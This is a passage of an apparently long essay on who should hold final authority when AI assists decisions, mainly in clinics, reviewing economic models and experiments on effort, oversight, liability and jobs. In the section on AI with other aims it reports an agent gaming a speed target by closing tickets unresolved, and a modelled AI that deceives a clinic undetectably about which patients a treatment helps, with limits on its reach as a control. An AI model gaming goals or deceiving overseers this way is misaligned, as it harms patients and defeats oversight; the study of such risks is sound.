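where g′(e) is the cost of a little more effort. Without the final say, her work pays off only if the AI has found nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E:

(1 − E)b = g′(e)

Since β is at most 1, the left-hand side is never larger in the second condition than in the first. Her effort therefore falls when the AI takes over the final say, except when β = 1 and she likes the clinic's choice as much as her own. This is *effort crowd-out*, the fall in a person's own effort when an AI also supplies an answer. Some of it occurs even if she keeps the final say, because E appears in both conditions, so a better AI reduces her effort under either arrangement.

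### A worked example

Let B and b both equal 1, α = 0.8, β = 0.5, and the cost of effort be e²/2, so that g′(e) = e. The physician's effort is then 1 − 0.5E if she has the final say and 1 − E if the AI has it. With no AI, her effort is 1, so she always finds her favourite option and the clinic gets 0.8.

At E = 0.5, her effort is 0.75 if she decides. The clinic gets 0.75 × 0.8 from her findings and 0.25 × 0.5 from the AI's, for a total of 0.725. If the AI decides, her effort drops to 0.5, and the clinic gets 0.5 from the AI's findings and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 from hers, for a total of 0.700.

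| AI reliability (E) | Effort if she decides | Clinic's payoff | Effort if the AI decides | Clinic's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 0.800 | – | – |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.725 | 0.50 | 0.700 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.756 | 0.33 | 0.756 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.781 | 0.25 | 0.800 |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.845 | 0.10 | 0.908 |

Putting the two effort levels into the clinic's payoffs gives a formula for each arrangement:

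Physician decides: 0.8 − 0.4E + 0.5E²

AI decides: 0.8 − 0.6E + 0.8E²

The difference in favour of the AI is 0.3E² − 0.2E, which is positive when E is above 2/3. But the clinic could also do without the AI and get 0.8. Giving the AI the final say beats that only if 0.8E² is more than 0.6E, which requires E above 0.75. If the clinic uses an AI with a reliability of 0.7, the AI should therefore have the final say, but the clinic would do better not to use it.

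The working paper's special case for power-function costs has the ratio of the two effort levels upside down. This error makes AI authority appear optimal at every reliability for the cost function used here, whereas the effort conditions give the threshold of 2/3.

Even at E = 0.9, a physician who has the final say is not fully in control. She learns nothing in 45 percent of cases, and in nine-tenths of those she accepts the AI's recommendation. The AI therefore has real authority over about 40 percent of patients, although she has formal authority over all of them.

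The 0.75 threshold depends on the generous assumption that the physician never fails when working alone. (Athey and colleagues rule this out in their general model by making certainty infinitely costly, but the simple cost function allows it.) If effort costs twice as much, e² instead of e²/2, she succeeds alone only half the time and the clinic gets 0.4. An AI with a reliability of 0.5 then raises the clinic's payoff to about 0.61 with her in charge. Any AI is now better than none, so the warning against mediocre AI no longer holds in this example. The 2/3 threshold for who should decide doesn't change, because it depends on the ratio between her two effort levels and doubling the cost halves both.

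### Four kinds of AI, two of them deliberately worse

Athey and colleagues sort AI systems by who should have the final say and by whether the principal would want a better AI.

*Replacement AI* has the final say, and the principal wants it to be as good as possible. The AI with 0.9 reliability is an example. *Augmentation AI* leaves the final say with a person whose effort falls only a little as the AI improves, so improvements are still worth having. An example is the half-reliable AI used by the physician with doubled effort costs. Susan Athey, in an interview with Miller (2020) for Stanford's business school, gave the examples of systems that rank loan or job applications but don't decide on them.

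Under *Unreliable AI*, the AI has the final say, but the principal keeps its reliability below what is technically possible so that people keep working. This can't be the best policy in the worked example, because the clinic's payoff falls and then rises as E increases. The clinic's best choice is therefore either no AI or the most reliable one available. Limiting the AI's reliability makes sense if effort drops sharply above a certain level of reliability. Suppose the physician makes an effort of 0.9 when the AI's reliability is 0.5 or lower, but none when it is higher. The clinic then gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.86 from an AI with a reliability of 0.5, but only 0.80 from one with a reliability of 0.8.

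*Antagonistic AI* leaves the final say with a person but makes recommendations she dislikes, so that she works harder to avoid needing them. Suppose the physician is in charge, with the original costs and E = 0.5, but half of the AI's recommendations are now worth only 0.8 to the clinic and 0.1 to her. Relying on the AI is then less attractive to her, so her effort rises from 0.75 to 0.85 and the clinic's payoff rises from 0.725 to about 0.748. The clinic would still get more without AI (0.8), but if effort costs are somewhat higher, an antagonistic AI can be better for it than no AI.

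Athey gave Miller the example of a company whose hiring managers favour people who look like themselves. An unbiased AI would give these managers a reason to read every application, so that they could argue for their favourites. Athey acknowledged that this makes them work harder but doesn't remove their bias. The idea is harder to defend in medicine because, in the example just given, nearly 4 percent of patients would receive the worse recommendation to keep the physician alert for everyone else.

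### Paying for effort instead

In the model, a clinic has a reason to make its AI worse only because it can't pay the physician to be careful. Nobody can observe her effort, so the clinic can't write it into a contract. It could still pay her for results, but that becomes expensive as AI improves.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies people who check an AI's output and earn more when the final answer is right. Suppose the AI errs with probability p, a reviewer catches an error with probability e, and effort again costs e²/2. A reward R for each correct file then produces an effort of only R × p, because care makes no difference when the AI is already right. Keeping effort at 0.5 takes a reward of 5 per file if the AI errs in 10 percent of cases, and 50 if it errs in 1 percent. Yin and colleagues prove that even under more elaborate schemes, if pay depends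 only on accuracy, the amount needed to sustain effort grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer.

The proposed solution is to plant errors and pay reviewers for catching them. If 5 percent of files contain a planted error and each catch earns 10, reviewers' effort stays at 0.5 however good the AI is, and the average bonus is 0.25 per file. Hospitals could plant errors to keep reviewers attentive, as well as to test a tool before adopting it. Reviewers must be unable to tell the planted cases from real ones, and someone has to remove the errors before they reach patients. The method also requires a person to look at each case before anything is done, so it can't help once the AI acts alone.

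Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes related research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who also find that a firm may rationally prefer a less reliable AI. It suggests that a better option is an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know which tasks to check.

*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which AI makes adequate work much easier but careful work only slightly easier. Suppose careless work turns out well 90 percent of the time, careful work always does, and the extra effort of being careful is equivalent to 0.05 in pay. The worker will be careful only if her pay for a good result is at least 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5. If AI widens the effort gap to 0.08, the required pay rises to 0.8, and the firm may settle for careless work.

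### An AI with other aims

The basic model assumes that an AI with an answer picks exactly what the clinic wants. At E = 0.9 with the AI in charge, the clinic's payoff is 0.908, of which 0.9 comes from the AI's choices. If those choices are worth only 88 percent as much as the clinic's favourite, the payoff drops to 0.8 and the clinic gains nothing from deploying the AI.

A shortfall can arise because nobody can write down everything the principal wants. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that is told to resolve customer tickets quickly and closes them unresolved. The vendor may also influence the system's goals.

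In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider a harder case, in which the principal doesn't know whether the AI shares her goals. Suppose a clinic has a treatment that works for 40 percent of patients. Treating someone it helps is worth 1, and treating anyone else is worth −1. With no further information, the clinic treats nobody and gets 0. It then gives the AI a new fact about each patient that splits them into groups of 40 and 60 percent. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who benefit, the AI reports this, and the clinic gets 0.4. At worst, the groups are the same, but the AI reports that the treatment works for two-thirds of the larger group and nobody in the smaller one. This fits the known 40 percent average, so the clinic can't detect the lie. It treats the larger group, none of whom benefit, and gets −0.6.

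Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting how many patients the AI can affect. If 25 percent of patients need the treatment and the AI receives only a fact that singles out 1 percent of them, it can cause at most that 1 percent to be treated wrongly. The AI in their model gives advice, but the same reasoning supports limiting an AI that prescribes on its own to a short list of drugs. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) likewise concludes that delegating every kind of problem requires near-perfect alignment, but that delegating particular kinds can be rational even if the AI is moderately misaligned, as long as it is sufficiently better informed.

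Athey and colleagues' framework already allows this, since the final say can depend on anything both sides observe. The clinic could let the AI decide simple renewals and keep physicians in charge of patients with kidney disease. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) offers a test for the cases the clinic sends to physicians. Delegating a case is worthwhile only if the principal, here the clinic, would make the same choice as the physician if it knew what the physician knows.

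### When the same decision comes up again

Athey and colleagues model a single decision in which everyone knows E from the start, but a clinic renews prescriptions every day and has to find out how reliable its program is. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes continually adjusting the AI's authority as evidence about its reliability comes in, an approach of which Utah's phases are a cruder version.

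Such adjustment may be harder when it means returning authority to people, because they learn by doing the work. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) treats keeping them involved as an investment that may slow work now but builds skill for later. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models lost skill as a loss that users bear when they stop relying on AI, and that grows the longer they have relied on it. A clinic that expects to need its physicians again should therefore require reliability comfortably above 2/3 before it hands over the final say.

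*AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) finds that the more credible an AI is, the less it needs formal authority, because people follow it anyway. If physicians already accept nearly everything a program recommends, giving it the formal right to decide would change few decisions, though it would still weaken the physicians' reason to investigate.

The model also leaves out the effort of carrying out the chosen option. Itoh and Morita (2025), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority Revisited*, include that effort and find that delegation is more likely when the same person gathers the information and implements the decision. This favours letting the physician decide on treatments she has to manage for months. It has little bearing on a renewal, which a program can send to the pharmacy in a second.

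There is little direct evidence on who should hold the final say. In *From Automation to Augmentation*, Espinal Maya (2026) reviewed 120 papers on human-centred workplaces and found only 14 with evidence on how to allocate decision authority.

### Liability and the patient

The model includes no penalty for a bad outcome. Suppose the physician owes a penalty ℓ whenever neither she nor the AI finds an answer. With the AI in charge, her effort becomes (1 − E)(1 + ℓ). At E = 0.9, raising her effort from 0.1 to 0.5 takes a penalty of 4, four times what she gains from getting her own way. At E = 0.99, reaching 0.5 takes a penalty of 49. Liability, like pay for accuracy, has less effect on her effort as the AI gets better.

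Liability can also change how a physician uses the AI. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (Xiao, 2026) models physicians who switch from AI-assisted to independent diagnosis once their share of liability passes a threshold. The threshold is lower when the possible loss is more severe and higher when independent diagnosis takes more effort. In the model, the online platform sets the physicians' share and does best by keeping it below the threshold, so that they keep using the AI. Chan argues in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* that when the AI itself acts as the doctor, liability can work as intended only if the medical record separates the AI's errors from the patient's failure to follow instructions and from the natural course of the disease.

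The model counts the patient's interests only to the extent that the clinic or the physician cares about her. At E = 0.9, nobody finds an answer in 9 percent of cases if the AI has the final say, compared with 4.5 percent if the physician does. The model scores these cases as zero because the clinic does nothing, but doing nothing may be the most harmful result for a woman whose tablets run out on Friday. The clinic gains 0.063 per case by giving the AI the final say. If each unanswered case harms the patient by more than 1.4, on the scale where the clinic's best result is worth 1, the extra harm to patients outweighs that gain. A complete account would also count the benefit to any patients who do better under the clinic's choice than under the physician's. The clinic has no reason to make that calculation unless somebody holds it accountable for the harm.

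## Whether a human check improves the decision

The model of Athey and colleagues leaves out an AI's confident mistakes. The usual safeguard against them is to have a person check the output, which helps only if the person corrects more errors than she introduces. In experiments, a person and an AI together have done better than either alone in some settings but not on average, contrary to what supporters of human review often claim.

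### Pooled experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. To combine results from different tasks, they expressed each difference as *Hedges' g*, roughly the gap between two groups in standard deviations, where 0.5 counts as medium-sized. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

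The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone. More than nine in ten comparisons could show whether AI helps people but not whether adding a person improves on the AI alone. A hospital that only compares its physicians with and without the software may conclude that the two work well together, even if the software would do better without the physicians.

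The same researchers' 2024 analysis, which covered 106 experiments and mostly older forms of AI, had a similar result. People and AI together did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) stresses that the result depended on which was better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. If that holds generally, a human check loses its value as the AI improves.

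Results varied so much between experiments that neither average predicts the result in a particular clinic. AI agents also did most of the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage. They did find that combinations worked better when people and AI divided the work. Their data can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement, but a randomised experiment on fact-checking can.

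### When the AI should decide alone

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) gives a method for dividing cases between humans and AI. (This is Nikhil Agarwal, not the Ajay Agrawal who wrote about prediction and judgment.) The method applies to questions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true. The AI outputs x, the probability that the statement is true. This probability must be *calibrated*, so that, for example, 80 percent of the statements marked 0.8 are true.

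An AI that decides alone picks the likelier answer, so it is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). At x = 0.8 it answers "true" and is right 80 percent of the time, and at x = 0.2 it answers "false" with the same success. V(x) is the probability that a person who sees x classifies the case correctly. It reflects her own knowledge, how hard she works and any mistakes she makes in weighing the AI's estimate against her own. For the highest accuracy, the AI should decide alone wherever

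V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

Someone who weighed the evidence perfectly would never meet this condition, because she could always copy the AI when she had nothing to add. V(x) falls below the AI's accuracy only if people override good predictions too often. These are some of the values that Agarwal and colleagues estimated:

| AI's estimate that the statement is true (x) | AI alone is right | Person who sees x is right | Who should decide |
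|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% | Person |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% | AI |

The rule treats both kinds of error as equally bad, so the physician who scored kidney harm at 100 and a held prescription at 4 would need to compare expected harm instead of accuracy. The method allows this if the clinic measures the reviewer's results on the same scale.

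It also depends on the assumption that V is a function of x alone, so V does not change with how the AI words its estimate or which other cases it keeps for itself. If that is true, researchers can measure V once and then predict the accuracy of any way of dividing the cases.

### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 people on the online platform Prolific to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements and saw an estimate from GPT-4o, then a leading model, of the probability that each was true. Participants earned 35 cents per correct answer and could search the web, which GPT-4o could not. They got 73.5 percent right, almost the same as the 73.3 percent GPT-4o would have scored alone. They did better than GPT-4o when its estimate was between 0.33 and 0.69, but worse when it was closer to 0 or 1.

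The researchers used these results to predict the accuracy of several arrangements, and in September 2024 they tested five of them with about 2,000 new participants. Each participant judged 40 statements, eight under each arrangement, for a total of 80,000 judgments.

| Arrangement | Expected from first stage | Measured in second stage |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
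| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels (likely false, uncertain, likely true) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest unaided | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% |

People who checked every statement with the AI's help did much better than people without it, but about a point worse than the AI alone. Selective automation, in which the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest, beat both. Showing people the AI's estimate for their cases added only 0.2 points, which could be chance, so nearly all the gain came from dividing the cases rather than from people and AI working on the same one.

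Selective automation also cut the average time per statement from 45 seconds to 16. The longer time was for people checking every statement with the AI's estimate, and the shorter was the average over all statements when the AI decided the cases where its confidence was high and people handled the rest unaided. Even a statistical rule that combined people's reported probabilities with the AI's as well as possible reached only 75.3 percent, so a better way of merging the two estimates would hardly have helped.

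Participants did worse than the AI on its confident cases mainly because they trusted their own judgment too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29 percent were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised participants' accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight they gave the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. Seeing the AI's estimates also made participants work a little less, as the theory of effort crowd-out predicts, but this had little effect on the quality of their own information.

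A clinic could estimate V(x) without an experiment, from records of the AI's estimates, its reviewers' decisions and the right answers. The right answers are usually the hardest to get. For example, Utah's published results show how often physicians questioned Doctronic's program, but not how often the physicians were correct.

### A stronger AI

GPT-4o was an old model by the 2026 revision, so Agarwal and colleagues recalculated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, using 5,000 of the statements and the V they had already measured.

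| AI | AI alone | People see every estimate and decide | Best division of cases | Share left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no web access | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web access | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, leaving the uncertain cases to people adds more than two points. With Sol and web access, it adds less than half a point, even though people still decide about one case in seven. Most of those cases are near the edge of the range where people do better than Sol, so human decisions improve the result only slightly. Requiring a person to decide every case would now produce 34 more errors per 1,000 statements than letting Sol decide alone.

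These figures are predictions, because no new participants worked with Sol. People might learn to defer to a model that is so often right. The researchers also checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the answer key. Sol is therefore probably more accurate than the table shows, and the small remaining benefit from people is less certain.

### Radiologists and the same X-ray

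The people checking Wikipedia facts were amateurs paid cents, and their task was far from critical. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first issued in 2023) tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays. The radiologists saw the image alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the readings against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

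The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their assessments closer to its own but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved their accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure. Clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced the radiologists' error by 4 percent, so they had information to add to its predictions. The best rule for combining their unaided readings with the AI's would have outperformed 86 percent of them, but the radiologists themselves could not combine the two well. In the best arrangement Agarwal and colleagues found, either the AI alone or an unaided radiologist decided most cases, and a radiologist using the AI decided few.

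The radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI's evidence too little weight (0.26, where 1 is full weight, compared with 0.88 for their own), and they treated the AI's reading as independent of theirs, although both came from the same image. Underweighting the evidence would, by itself, only have made the AI's advice less useful. Treating the readings as independent can make the advice harmful, because the advice may push a radiologist away from a correct conclusion that already took the same evidence into account.

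### When a second opinion repeats the first

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a general model of this problem. Suppose a physician and a program both estimate a patient's kidney function from many small pieces of evidence. The *information overlap*, λ, is the share of the program's evidence that the physician already has. If the program uses ten facts and she knows six of them, λ is 0.6. *Correlation neglect* means she treats the program's estimate as fully independent of her own, and so counts those six facts twice.

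The model measures the quality of each source by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the physician's evidence and τ_A that of the AI's. The expected squared errors are:

Physician alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)

AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)

Physician with AI: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first part of the last formula is the error she would make if the two sources really were independent. The second part is the cost of overlap, which disappears when λ is 0. With λ = 0.6 and both τ₀ and τ_H equal to 1, the best arrangement changes twice as the AI improves:

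| AI precision (τ_A) | Physician alone | Physician with AI | AI alone | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.833 | Physician alone |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.500 | Physician with AI |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.400 | AI alone |

A weak AI makes this physician's decisions slightly worse, because it mostly repeats what she already knows. An AI as good as the physician improves her decisions, and a much better one should decide without her.

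Amin and colleagues show that there are three such paths, depending on the overlap λ. If λ is below 0.5, even a weak AI helps, so the physician should use AI advice as soon as it is available, and later the AI should decide alone. If λ is between 0.5 and a second threshold, a weak AI does harm, and the path has the three stages in the table. Above the second threshold, the physician should never use the AI as an adviser. She should decide alone until the AI becomes more precise than she is, and then the AI should decide alone. The second threshold is 1/2 + τ_H/(2(τ₀ + τ_H)), or 0.75 in this example.

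All three paths end in automation only because the physician keeps double-counting, however good the AI becomes. If she allowed for the overlap correctly, she would always add something. Whether people can learn to do this is disputed. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines all 74 studies from the 2024 pooled analysis and attributes that analysis's pessimistic result to experimental designs that paid too little attention to learning. This is a fair objection to experiments in which people use an unfamiliar AI for half an hour, but the radiologists saw fifty worked examples before they started and still made both mistakes.

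Shared evidence may also limit how far the fact-checking results apply. In fact-checking, people's assessments correlated only weakly with GPT-4o's (between 0.13 and 0.20 after accounting for the right answer), whereas a radiologist and an AI look at the same image. When the two share a lot of evidence, V may depend on more than x, and predictions based on it become less reliable. In forecasting, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds a related problem. Collaboration helps only if human and AI errors are related in particular ways, and current models do not meet those conditions on real forecasting questions. Prompts designed to make the models err differently from people had little effect.

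### When accepting the AI's answer is rational

A reviewer who is trying to get the answer right may also have 120 files to finish. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) shows that a well-informed reviewer can have good reason to accept an answer she could have improved.

Suppose a right decision earns her γ, a wrong one costs her β, and working out a case herself takes effort worth c. The AI is right with probability p_A and she is right with probability p_H. Her expected payoffs are:

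Accept the AI's answer: p_A γ − (1 − p_A)β

Work it out herself: p_H γ − (1 − p_H)β − c

Subtracting one from the other shows that she does better by accepting whenever

(γ + β)(p_H − p_A) < c

The first bracket is what she has at stake, and the second is her accuracy advantage over the AI. With stakes of 10 and an advantage of 0.05, checking is worth 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 to her, which is less than the 0.6 she assigns to the effort. She therefore accepts the AI's answer even though her own would be right more often, which is called *rational deference*.

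The stakes in the formula are the reviewer's own. If the patient has 100 at stake, the same check is worth 5 to him, more than eight times what it costs her. She would check if her own stakes were raised above 12. But if the AI is as accurate as she is, her advantage is zero, and no bonus or penalty for accuracy gives her a reason to check.

*Automation bias* has a similar effect but a different cause. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, defines it as the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. It describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong.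 For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. Some of this drop may have been reasonable deference to a system that had been right ten times in a row, but the result for the patient would be the same.

Bad advice can also make a reviewer less accurate than no advice would. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below their unaided level. This finding is compatible with the chest X-ray study, in which radiologists gave the AI too little weight, because a reviewer who can't tell good advice from bad can make both mistakes.

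Holstein and colleagues tested whether pay could change this. They had 180 people classify blurred images with AI advice, in three groups with the same maximum pay. One group earned a fixed amount for each right answer. The second earned less per right answer but received a bonus for each image they solved themselves and got right. The third could earn a larger bonus, but only on images where the AI was not confident.

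| Group | Accepted the AI's answer without trying | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where people tend to beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| Bonus on every image | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| Bonus only where the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

A bonus on every image made results slightly worse. Many participants chose to solve an image themselves and then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus. The targeted bonus helped on the images where people could contribute most, but it raised overall accuracy by only one point, and participants completed fewer images. Software that records only whether a reviewer opened a file and entered her own answer would count the copied answers as independent checks.

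### Trials with clinicians

The best-known clinical result is from 2024. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with a large language model and some with only their usual resources. The physicians with the model scored 76 percent and the others 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Access to the model barely helped the physicians, even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than those without it.

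Later work is more favourable to AI assistance. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but the combination rarely beats both the clinician and the AI. Clinicians benefited more when they looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they looked at one after the other. This weakens the case for the common design in which the AI finishes its work and a person then signs it off. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, likewise found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone. The quality of documentation improved, but 26 to 36 percent of it still contained factual errors.

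*Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* compared physicians alone, physicians with AI and the AI alone on five cases. They scored 29.0, 33.6 and 33.8 respectively, so physicians did much better with the AI but no better than the AI alone. Five cases are weak evidence by themselves, but the result fits the pattern in the pooled experiments.

Some trials in ordinary practice are more reassuring about deference. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases before they saw a specialist. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had its help from the notes of those who did not, so they found no sign that physicians were copying its assessments, but also no sign that it changed their decisions for better or worse. *Large Language Models in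 Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes another randomised study, in which people working with AI screened cancer patients for trials as accurately as people reading the charts by hand, and much faster. A human check that adds no accuracy may still be acceptable if the same person would otherwise have to do all the work.

Better diagnosis may not lead to better health either. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, by the physician Rajiva Gupta, mentions a 2026 trial in Kenya in which AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task, not what happened to patients. Most of those studies reported benefits from working with AI, but as with the German mammogram study, this does not show that the clinicians improved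 on the AI.

### What people might still add

A human check can improve a decision when the person has *private information*, meaning things they know and the AI does not. In the experiments, clinical history helped the radiologists, and web searches probably gave the fact-checkers an advantage over a model that could not search. But this advantage lasts only while the AI lacks the information, and a renewal program, for example, can ask the woman whether she is travelling on Saturday.

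Physicians can also inform the AI. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* describes a 2025 study in which physicians' input improved generative AI's diagnoses of complex cases. Several people may contribute more than one reviewer does. According to analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups that combined people and AI systems diagnosed written cases best because the people and the AI made different mistakes. Both results support using clinicians' knowledge, but neither shows that a single clinician should have final approval of the AI's answer.

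Rare cases are a stronger argument for a human check, though the experiments could hardly test it. Amin and colleagues show how two sources that are of little use alone can be valuable together. In their example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a physician and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient and the other's opinion is unknown, the chance that she has the disease is 6.5 percent. If both flag her, it is 83 percent, which may be enough to justify treatment. The calculation assumes that they use separate evidence, so it would not apply to two readings of the same X-ray.

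Average accuracy would not show this benefit. A reviewer who caught every case of that disease would raise overall accuracy by at most 0.1 points, but the second stage of the fact-checking experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 1.4 points or more. The main chest X-ray results cover two broad categories of abnormality, not rare diseases.

Neither experiment tested *shifting data*, where the world changes after the AI has learned from it. The fact-checkers worked with calibrated estimates, and both stages drew on the same collection of statements. Suppose a program is right in 95 percent of the cases it marks as 95 percent certain, and a physician who examines the patient herself is right in 85 percent of them. The program should decide those cases. If a new drug formulation then cuts the program's accuracy to 70 percent while it still marks them as 95 percent certain, the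 physician is more accurate by 15 points. Reluctance to follow a confident AI, which lowered accuracy in the experiments, would now protect patients, provided the physician still examines them and has kept the skill to do it well.

These experiments also could not measure *correlated AI errors*, because they scored cases one at a time. If a program makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 renewals, its accuracy is 99 percent whether the mistakes are scattered or all come from one faulty rule about a drug interaction. The faulty rule is more dangerous, since it can harm every patient who takes that combination before anyone notices. Different physicians would be less likely to make the same mistake at once.

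Physicians could find such a fault by reviewing a random sample of renewals instead of approving every one. If they review 5 percent, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the 100 mistakes is over 99 percent. They would still have to recognise it as a mistake, and a monthly sample would come too late for drugs that can do serious harm within days.

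## What happens to expert jobs when the decision is automated

A clinic needs far fewer physician hours if its physicians review 5 percent of renewals than if they approve every one. Whether the remaining work pays better or worse depends on which tasks the program has taken over. *Expertise*, a 2025 paper by the economists Autor and Thompson, sets out a theory of how automating different tasks affects pay and tests it on four decades of American jobs.

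In one model of work, a job is a bundle of tasks, some of which need expertise, meaning competence that most workers lack without training. A worker can do any task at or below her level of expertise but none above it. To hold the job, she must be able to do every task in the bundle that a machine does not do, because employers can't easily split the bundle up.

### Losing the easiest task or the hardest

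Suppose a job consists of four tasks that take equal time and require expertise at levels 1, 2, 3 and 4. A town has 100 workers, 25 at each level, so only the 25 at level 4 can do the whole job. A machine then takes over one task.

| | Before | Machine does the easiest task | Machine does the hardest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks left | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Average expertise | 2.5 | 3 | 2 |
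| Workers who can do the job | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Time for each task in an eight-hour day | 2 hours | 2 hours 40 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes |

Either way, each worker can finish a third more cases. If the machine does the easiest task, nobody new qualifies, and the 25 experts' pay rises because they spend their whole day on work that few others can do. If it does the hardest task, the 25 workers at level 3 also qualify. Employment in the occupation grows, and competition lowers the original experts' pay, though the newcomers may earn more than they did elsewhere.

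The averages make the two cases look more symmetrical than they are. Losing the easiest task raises the average to 3, but workers still need level 4 expertise to enter the job, as they did before. In the theory, entry depends on the hardest remaining task, but Autor and Thompson's data measure the average, a mismatch they acknowledge. So when they predict that employment falls as average expertise rises, they mean that it falls relative to other occupations, which are gaining newly qualified workers.

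The number of jobs also depends on demand. Autor and Thompson assume that when a job's output gets cheaper, customers buy so much more of it that the extra productivity doesn't reduce employment. If customers instead want the same number of cases as before, 75 workers can do what 100 did.

### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

Autor and Thompson measured expertise by the wording of official job descriptions. Specialists invent words for things they deal with every day and outsiders rarely encounter, so a rare word that belongs to one field, such as "elasticity" in economics, is a sign of expertise. A rare word used in many fields, such as "pernicious", counts for less. They scored words using 60,000 samples of school and college reading, then averaged the word scores for each task and the task scores for each occupation.

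The study compared task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations to find which tasks had disappeared, survived or appeared. It used a language model to match tasks that the two sources worded differently. It then compared those changes with wages and employment in 1980 and 2018.

The scores track pay fairly well. Occupations that scored one standard deviation higher paid about 18 percent more in 1980 and 36 percent more in 2018. But for individual jobs, the scores can be badly wrong. Dental assistants score higher than financial managers, who earn more than twice as much. The managers probably score lower because their job descriptions are full of vague phrases such as "improve efficiency".

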